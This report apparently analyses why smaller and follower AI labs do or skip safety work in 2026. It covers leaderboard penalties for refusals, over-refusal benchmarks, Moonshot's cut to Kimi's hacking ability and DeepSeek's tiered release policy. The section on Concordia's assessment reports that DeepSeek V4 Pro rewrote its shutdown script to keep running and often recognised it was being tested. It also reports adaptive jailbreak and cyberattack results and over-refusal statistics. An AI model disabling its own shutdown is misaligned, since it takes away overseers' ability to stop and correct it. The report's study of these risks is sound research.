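Ai2 and MiniMax can afford refusal training, but in the Index only very rich companies have published the most thorough tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had nine specialists in biology and two in chemistry try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with 350 virology questions that it kept private, so that no model could have learned the answers from the internet. It also asked three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures that experts had written out, and compared the model's answers with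 those of 12 people with doctorates. Google DeepMind and Meta published detailed tests too. The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

Some of the missing safety assessments would have cost almost nothing extra. Zhipu's report on its GLM-5 model gives a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of whether an AI can find flaws in real software, and presents the score as an achievement. Anthropic also ran CyberGym, but as part of its assessment of whether Claude would be dangerous if hackers used it. Zhipu had already run the test, so it only needed to consider what the result meant for misuse and report its conclusion.

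Even the richest companies leave out what is probably the most informative test, a human uplift trial. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with the model's help, and others attempt it without. The difference in their results shows how much the model helps. According to the institute, no company had conducted such a trial on the flagship model that the Index assessed. These trials take months and require many volunteers, but Google could pay for one.

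Money alone doesn't make a developer do safety work, since xAI, Alibaba and Tencent had plenty and did or published little. It's less clear whether a developer needs a lot of money for the expensive tests. Zhipu, Mistral, Ai2 and the Apertus team haven't published anything like Anthropic's work with biologists, possibly because they couldn't afford it. But the companies that publish such tests also make the most capable models, and a developer whose model can barely follow a laboratory procedure has less reason to hire nine biologists, even if it can afford them.

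A better comparison would follow one developer before and after it became rich, while its country and laws stayed the same. DeepSeek may provide one, because it was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). If DeepSeek skipped expert tests only because they cost too much, it should start running them soon.

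## Do leaderboards and user ratings penalize safer models?

Even a well-funded lab might hesitate to make its model stricter if that lowered the model's public ranking. The best-known public ranking is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later used the name LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the method in 2024, they had about 240,000 votes. By November 22, 2026, the text ranking alone had more than three million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

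Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo system in chess. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 percent of the time. Arena can also correct for style, since voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout. It lists a model only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes.

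The leading models have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, lists a Google model first with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 22nd with 1488 in the ranking for the third week of November 2026. By the rating formula, the leader would beat Kimi K3 in only about 56 percent of votes. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other, so a lab can gain several places by pleasing slightly more voters.

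A high leaderboard rank matters more to a follower lab than to OpenAI, whose next model people will try anyway. Arena's November page recommended a model by Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, to software companies as nearly as good as the best at a tenth of the price. Few of those companies would otherwise have considered Xiaomi. Arena says that its users' votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in saying so, because it sells evaluations. That business was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

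### How voters treat refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 Arena comparisons in which the visitor made a single request. Pasch separated ethical refusals, in which a model declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the information or ability to help. In some answers, the model gave a caveat but still tried to help.

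Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a small language model to label the rest. The model agreed with the hand labels on 88 percent of the answers held back for testing. Some of its labels are wrong, but random mistakes would tend to shrink the differences between groups, and those differences are large.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
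| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4 percent of the time and a technical refusal 13 percent. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points even after controlling for the models involved and the length of their answers, so the penalty doesn't arise only because weak models refuse more.

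Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly bad. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 30 percent of the requests that led to ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged requests won 11 percent of votes, compared with 7 percent for refusals of the rest. Refusals of requests flagged as illegal activity won 15 percent and tied 51 percent. Many of those ties probably occurred because both models refused. A refusal therefore hurts a model's rating less when its rival also refuses.

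Longer refusals also did better, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length, as did refusals that addressed the user's topic. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues with 480 participants, found that people's reactions depended far more on how the model responded than on whether the user had meant harm. A response that gave general information but left out the usable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal.

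Voters may dislike getting no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers the AI had made up than with refusals. Adding an explanation raised their average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low. If voters also prefer a false answer to none, their ratings are a poor guide to whether a model should have refused.

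### What the penalty does to a model's rank

A large penalty on a few requests may hardly change a model's overall rating. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 27 requests in every 1,000 on ethical grounds, about the average in Pasch's data, and the other refuses none. Count a win as 1 and a tie as one half. An ordinary answer then earns 0.36 + 0.31/2 = 0.515 on average, and an ethical refusal earns 0.08 + 0.41/2 = 0.285. The stricter model's average is

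0.973 × 0.515 + 0.027 × 0.285 ≈ 0.509.

It loses 0.6 percentage points, or about 4 rating points. Even if it lost every vote on the requests it refused, it would drop only about 10 rating points. A model that refused one request in ten would lose about 16 rating points, roughly the gap between seventh and 22nd place in November's ranking.

A four-point difference can still move a model a few places in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. Moonshot's later and stricter Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th, six points behind Kimi K3. But a week earlier IT之家, which treats gaps within the margin of error as ties, had put the two models two points apart. Those scores don't show whether the new restrictions lost Moonshot any votes.

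AI judges are more lenient than people toward ethical refusals. In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same answers that people had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, 27 percent of those judged by Llama and 8 percent of those judged by people. These figures exaggerate the difference because the AI judges declared fewer ties, which raises win rates for every type of answer. After adjusting for length and the other model's behavior, the penalty for ethical refusals was 32 percentage points with people, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Neither AI judge was more lenient than people toward technical refusals.

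This matters for labs that can't afford many human raters and use an AI judge to choose training examples instead. Such a lab might end up with a model that refuses more often than Arena voters like. Tuning the model to do well on Arena would then push it toward fewer refusals.

### Whether users leave after a refusal

Voting has no consequences for the voter, so people who vote against models that refuse requests may still use services that refuse. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for an effect of refusals on users' behavior in logs of real conversations with 15 models. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases, which separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

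The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The biggest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and for GPT-4.1 mini the estimate was within a percentage point of zero. Kireyev measured only whether people continued that conversation. Someone who stopped may have gone to a rival, or accepted the refusal and come back the next day.

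Kireyev expects the losses to matter most to businesses that build on someone else's model, such as companion apps, role-play sites and customer service bots. They can't adjust the model's refusals, so their main option is to choose a different model. A follower lab that wants their business therefore has a reason to make its models refuse less than the leaders' models do.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, reached a similar conclusion from Arena votes. They estimated that the strict policies of the leading closed models let weaker open models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same policy, the closed models could gain market share. This is a prediction from a statistical model, and nobody has imposed such a rule. It suggests that some trailing developers would lose more from a common standard than the leaders would,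 which makes them harder to persuade to accept one.

### Rankings that reward permissiveness

A few developers publish scores on tests where the goal is to refuse less. When Nous Research released Hermes 4 in August 2025, it included results from RefusalBench, a test of 166 requests in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), a higher score generally means fewer refusals, but Nous reversed the scoring for three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

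| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

A model that refused nothing would score only about 91 if every category had the same number of requests, because of the reversed categories. Nous evidently thinks some refusals are right. In the other 29 categories, though, a model gets the same low mark for refusing a dangerous request as for refusing a harmless one.

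Nous describes RefusalBench as an internal benchmark and uses it mainly to show customers how Hermes differs from its rivals. Venice used its low reported refusal rate in much the same way. These numbers help people who already want a permissive model choose one. They matter much less to DeepSeek or Moonshot, which compete for customers who look at general rankings.

### What the main rankings leave out

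The main capability rankings of 2026 don't include safety in the overall score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, builds its Intelligence Index from tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A lab that skipped every test for weapons risks would get the same score. Arena has an alignment ranking, but its *How It Works* lists it separately from the text and web development rankings.

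Followers can win attention in rankings where refusals are rare. IT之家 reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, which compares the web pages and applications that models build, and entered the overall top ten for the first time. Few people who ask for a web page want anything a model should refuse. Moonshot would therefore have gained very little in that ranking by weakening its safeguards, and could have strengthened them while losing very few votes, provided that the extra training didn't make the model worse at coding.

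Separate safety rankings have begun to appear. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one that the research group FAR.AI started in July for the safeguards of leading models. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

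Arena followed two days later with a safety ranking for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet, and AI graders decided whether the model had helped.

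The models complied with the request in about 15 percent of runs. The rate was 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small (from the American start-up Thinking Machines), 8.4 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax's earlier M2 had resisted every jailbreak in Holistic AI's tests, so a lab's good result with one chatbot is weak evidence of how its next model will behave as an agent. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model took some action before refusing, and a voter who read only the final answer would have seen just the refusal.

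These rankings could raise G by giving labs something to gain from strong safeguards. But they are only days or months old, and customers who look only at the overall capability ranking won't see their results.

### Fewer refusals without less safety

Users may be right to vote against a model that refuses their requests. In Pasch's data, 70 percent of the requests that led to ethical refusals had not triggered OpenAI's filter for harmful content. Many of these were requests for jokes or help with cheating in video games. The filter can miss harmful requests, but refusing to help someone cheat at a game mostly just makes a model worse.

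Refusals of unflagged requests account for about 3 of the 4 rating points in the earlier calculation, and refusals of flagged requests for about 1. If a lab could remove the unnecessary refusals and keep the rest, it would lose almost nothing on the leaderboard.

Researchers have tests for this defect. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe requests, many of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a computer process. It also contains 200 unsafe requests, so that a model can't pass by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses many more requests and also includes toxic ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 0.3 percent of the toxic requests, while Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 21.3 percent. But models that refused more toxic requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

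More recent training methods have weakened that link. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to consider whether its answer would be safe instead of deciding only whether to accept or refuse the request. If asked about a dangerous chemical, for example, it can explain the general principles and leave out the recipe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) reported that this made the model both safer and more helpful, especially for requests that could have a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and helpfulness is broader than over-refusal, but the result is good evidence that a developer can improve both safety and helpfulness.

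GPT-5 nevertheless scored lower than GPT-4o on RefusalBench. The judge may have counted some partial answers as refusals, or GPT-5 may have been stricter about the requests Nous chose. Either way, a developer guided by RefusalBench would have considered GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o.

Most smaller labs don't have OpenAI's staff or data. Adding harmless examples to STAR-1 reduced over-refusal but also reduced safety somewhat. The sales a lab would lose by doing the safety work (L) therefore depend partly on its skill.

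### Why rich developers do better on leaderboards

Leaderboards also favor rich developers for reasons unrelated to refusals. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena had let some developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Each version's early rating depends partly on luck, so a developer that publishes the best of 27 scores will tend to get a rating above the model's true level.

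Arena replied that the advantage is small, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. Even so, 11 points is more than twice what a model is estimated to lose by refusing requests on ethical grounds at an average rate. A follower that can enter only one version might be hurt more in the rankings by a rival's private tests than by its own safeguards, at least in the weeks after a launch, when publicity matters most.

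Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). Meta released a different model to the public. Arena's April 2026 policy requires developers that want a score for an unreleased model to publicly promise to make the model available within two weeks of the score's publication.

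The votes are useful for this tuning. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4 percent of Arena's data went to developers of closed models, and that training on such data could significantly improve a model's ranking. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on Arena and so had a stake in the complaint.

A developer with thousands of votes on its own model can see which refusals annoyed people and remove those that protected nobody. A smaller developer without that data may know only that its model is losing. If it responds by loosening all its refusals, it will seem to have chosen popularity over safety, though with better information it might have kept the refusals that mattered.

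## What led Moonshot and DeepSeek to adopt stricter measures in 2026?

Two leading Chinese labs became stricter in late 2026, even though competition gives follower labs reasons to loosen their safeguards. In October Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of a new Kimi model. In December DeepSeek published rules for deciding which models' weights it will release. Both had released powerful open-weight models with fewer precautions earlier in the year, so what happened between those releases and the new measures may help explain the change.

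### Moonshot gave up some hacking ability

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. In the meantime, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

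The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Nobody was defending the network, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers of those companies would get less help than the scores suggest.

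Evidence of weak safeguards evidently did not persuade Moonshot to wait. The company uploaded the weights four days after the agencies published these results. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that this was a day ahead of schedule.

Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The extra training made it better at coding and much better at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

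Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test gives a model three attempts to write a working attack on each recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web, gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
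| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, Moonshot would have beaten DeepSeek by about 5 points, but with them it trailed by about 5. Moonshot chose to release the weaker version, which a lab that cared only about winning customers would have had little reason to do. In the rule's terms, L was above zero and Moonshot accepted the loss, which counts against the idea that followers are simply unwilling to do safety work.

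But the loss was probably small. K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most programmers would never notice the missing hacking ability. Moonshot also had less reason to fear disappointing a few customers, because it had more than it could serve that summer. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

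Moonshot also kept most of the dangerous improvement. The uncut version gained 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The cuts give a target very little protection if an attacker knows of two flaws and needs only one attack to work. If the chances are independent, the uncut version would succeed about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.095²) and the released version about 96 percent (1 − 0.19²).

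Moonshot told reporters that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It never promised to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. By Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is an argument from marginal risk, so the hacking ability it permits will grow every time a leading company releases a model that is better at hacking.

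### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then puts it in one of three tiers.

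| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of unacceptable outcomes, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Written evidence that the remaining risk is well below the unacceptable level, and approval by the committee |

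TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model gets a separate tier for each area. An otherwise average chatbot that excelled at biology would therefore still face the strictest conditions. V4.1-Flash beat K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's hacking test, so DeepSeek's next model could well reach L2 for cyberattacks.

DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model on its own website and whether to publish the weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must be tested in all four areas without DeepSeek's server-side safeguards. This is an improvement because R1 resisted jailbreaks well only behind the hosted filter, which people who download the model don't get. An even stricter test would use a copy further trained to stop refusing requests.

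The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law, policy and product. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The policy also requires the people who test a model to be organisationally independent of those who release it. Even so, the final decision rests mostly with employees of a company that wants to publish its models.

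The policy has no fixed numerical limits and relies on expert judgment, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will include with future releases a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, but it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of how safe an L3 model is. Outsiders would learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient but couldn't check whether it was. The tiers also shift as others release stronger models, so a model that would be L3 today might be L1 in a year without having become any less dangerous.

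Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first serious test of the policy will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model that its customers want to download.

### The shutdown test

Eight days before the policy appeared, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a test of V4 Pro 0813, the version of DeepSeek's main model released on August 13. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the test. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. This makes the results more credible than DeepSeek's own tests would be, although a consultancy may still hope for more work from the same client.

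Concordia gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro a task in an environment where a script would shut the model down when it finished. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model disabled the script in 40 percent of the relevant runs without DeepSeek's hosted safeguards and in 12 percent with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept running.

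These figures are hard to interpret because the model showed signs of recognising that it was in a test in 80 percent of the runs without safeguards, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Concordia warned against treating the behavior as evidence of intent, and its public summary doesn't give the number of runs. Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, found in October that V4.1-Flash disabled its shutdown script in 39 percent of tests when the instructions only warned that a shutdown was coming. The rate fell below 3 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026). The model may often have treated the shutdown as another obstacle to finishing its work.

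Concordia also tried jailbreaks that it adjusted as the model responded. These lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the hosted safeguards restored 18 to 47 of those points. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August model was still much safer than the version DeepSeek released in April. Concordia rated the August model's dangerous abilities below those of the best models in all five areas it tested.

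DeepSeek more likely planned the test and the policy together than wrote the policy in response to these results, since eight days is a short time to design three tiers and set up a committee.

### Money, governments and rising ability

At least three things changed for these labs in 2026. DeepSeek raised a lot of money, governments paid more attention to open-weight models, and the models became better at dangerous tasks.

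| Date in 2026 | Event | Possible cause it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models | Ability |
| May | A Chinese law professor proposes three levels of control for open models | Beijing |
| Early July | Reuters reports that China's commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu | Beijing |
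| July | The White House accuses Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips | Washington |
| July | AISI finds that leading open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | Ability |
| August 13 | **DeepSeek releases a safer V4 Pro** | |
| Early October | News organisations report that DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion | Money |
| Mid-October | China proposes export controls on 23 AI-related technologies | Beijing |
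| October 23 | **Moonshot releases K3.1 Pro with less hacking ability** | |
| November 25 | **Concordia publishes the test that DeepSeek paid for** | |
| December 3 | **DeepSeek publishes its risk policy** | |

Money could partly explain DeepSeek's stricter measures. Peng reported in October that DeepSeek's funding round might reach $15 billion, and Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, gave the same figure in November and named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as backers. Concordia's report came out less than two months after the first news of the round. This timing is roughly what one would expect if a shortage of money had kept DeepSeek from paying for outside tests.

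But V4 Pro had become much safer by August, before anyone reported the new funding. DeepSeek also already had a hedge fund behind it. Concordia tested the model through its ordinary online interface, which surely cost far less than $12 billion, and the policy needed a document and a committee of existing staff. Tencent, which was never short of money, also hired outside firms in November to test its new Hy4 model before release. Something other than funding therefore seems to have made Chinese companies more interested in such tests that autumn.

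Pressure from Beijing fits the content of DeepSeek's policy more closely. Cheung and Wang describe a three-level scheme that Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open models, submit advanced ones to a security assessment, and mostly keep the most sensitive ones closed. DeepSeek's tiers look much like these. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in the October export proposals, Chinese officials distinguished between letting foreigners use a model online and transferring the model itself. DeepSeek's policy makes the same distinction. A company that expects such rules might write its own first, to influence the official ones or make them seem unnecessary.

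Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop open releases at any time, so it must have found the risk from K3 and DeepSeek V4 acceptable. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could plausibly change its mind. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the export proposals as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models. A lab whose foreign reputation depends on open weights would have good reason to avoid provoking Beijing.

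Earlier signals from Beijing could have prompted Moonshot's cuts, but the October proposals came too late. They appeared only about a week before K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot had to remove the data before it trained the model. Pressure also affected developers differently. By October 22 MiniMax had completed the same registration for open release as DeepSeek, yet its M3.1 Flash did badly in Arena's safety ranking for agents.

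Washington's complaints were mainly about chips. Besides the accusation against Moonshot, American officials said DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Removing hacking data doesn't address that charge, but it might help avert a ban on open-weight models from particular countries, which people in Washington were discussing by July.

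Rising ability is the most likely explanation for Moonshot's decision. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported AISI's finding that open models were catching up at hacking, and Moonshot then saw its own model's score rise steadily during training. The company gave this as its reason. DeepSeek's tiers also depend directly on how a model's abilities compare with its rivals'. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's model was behind, so in April the lab could still say that other developers had reached the same abilities first.

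The timing therefore suggests that the labs adopted stricter measures because their models had become more capable, probably with added pressure from Beijing, rather than because they had new funding. But two cases can't separate the effect of capability from that of government pressure, because both labs are Chinese, both were catching up, and both acted within six weeks of each other. The causes also affect one another. Mark Witzke, a researcher on technology policy, told Shen (2026), a reporter at the South China Morning Post, that China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of the best American ones. If so, government pressure increases as models improve, and the same improvement may also be attracting investors. A lab that caught up just as quickly in a country without such government pressure would be a more useful comparison.

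The leading companies' behavior may also have mattered, because a follower loses less by being careful when the leaders slow down. Liu notes that in November OpenAI said it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed a large training run from November to January.

### Laws that excuse smaller developers

Lawmakers have had to decide whether small companies can afford safety work. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic information about them and report serious incidents.

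The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and no exemption based on revenue. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

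6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's V3 was one of the best open-weight models of its time, but training it took only a third of the computing needed to reach the European threshold and about 3 percent of that needed to reach California's. Computing thresholds therefore tend to miss efficient labs. They are even less likely to cover developers who modify existing models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original computing. For a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, that would be about as much as training V3 from scratch.

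Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, small and medium-sized firms can comply in simpler ways, may be excused some reporting, and can ask the EU's AI Office for support with outside evaluations. The code may have influenced DeepSeek, whatever its size. Developers who follow it must assess cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's policy covers almost the same list and uses the Act's term, "systemic risk", in its title. DeepSeek could also have taken these ideas from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose red lines the policy cites.

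China's rules for services offered to its public don't exempt small companies. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. Under the national standard for these assessments, the provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of 500 or more questions that it should decline, and at most 5 percent of another 500 or more that it should answer. Many of the questions concern politics, and the standard has no equivalent of Anthropic's work with biologists. But hundreds of services have registered, including many from small companies, which suggests that a small developer can pay for a few thousand test questions when it can't operate without them.

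China's rules may also explain DeepSeek's ethics committee. Regulations from 2023 require organisations whose AI research raises sensitive ethical questions to set up such a committee with at least seven members, the same minimum that DeepSeek adopted.

An exemption for small firms assumes that enforcing the duty would ruin them or drive them out of the market. That may be true of a start-up with ten employees, but revenue is a poor measure of what an AI lab can spend. A lab that raised $12 billion from investors and earned $400 million a year would be exempt from SB 53's main duties. Under the EU's usual definition, an independent company with 200 employees and €40 million in sales counts as small or medium-sized even if it has billions in the bank.

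The exemption also leaves G low for a developer that could afford the work but doesn't want to do it, because there is no penalty for skipping it. A company close to the limit might even avoid growing. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. It would then need $25 million in sales above the $500 million limit to cover the cost of the duties. That would affect only a few companies, and it would make little difference to a fast-growing lab.

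A law could instead base its duties on what a model can do, as DeepSeek's tiers do, so that a lab couldn't avoid them by training a capable model cheaply. But someone would have to test the model to find out which duties applied, and the cost of testing is one of the main reasons for exempting small developers.

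## Would free or subsidized safety methods change behavior?

Lawmakers who believe small developers can't afford safety work don't have to exempt them, because a government or foundation could pay for the work. Some organisations already give away tests and software. Whether more of this help would change what developers do depends on why they skip the work now.

### Three invented firms

Suppose three firms are deciding whether to test a new model and strengthen its refusals. The table applies the rule C ≤ B and G ≥ C + L to each firm, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

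| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work (C) | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Lost sales (L) | 50 | 300 | 100 |
| Gain (G) | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| Money available (B) | 200 or more | 200 or more | 100 |
| Result of doing the work (G − C − L) | −100 | −450 | +100 |
| Result if the method is free (G − L) | +100 | −250 | +400 |

Without a subsidy, the safety work would leave Firm 1 $100,000 worse off, so a subsidy that covers half the cost is just enough to change its decision. But the subsidy has to go towards the work. If a foundation gave Firm 1 $100,000 in cash with no conditions, the work would still cost more than it brought in, and the firm would do better to spend the money on something else.

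Firm 2 would lose 250 even if the method were free, because its customers would leave. To adopt it, the firm would need a payment that depends on doing the work, a penalty for not doing it, or new customers who ask for it. A method that reduces L, such as refusal training that annoys fewer users, could also help.

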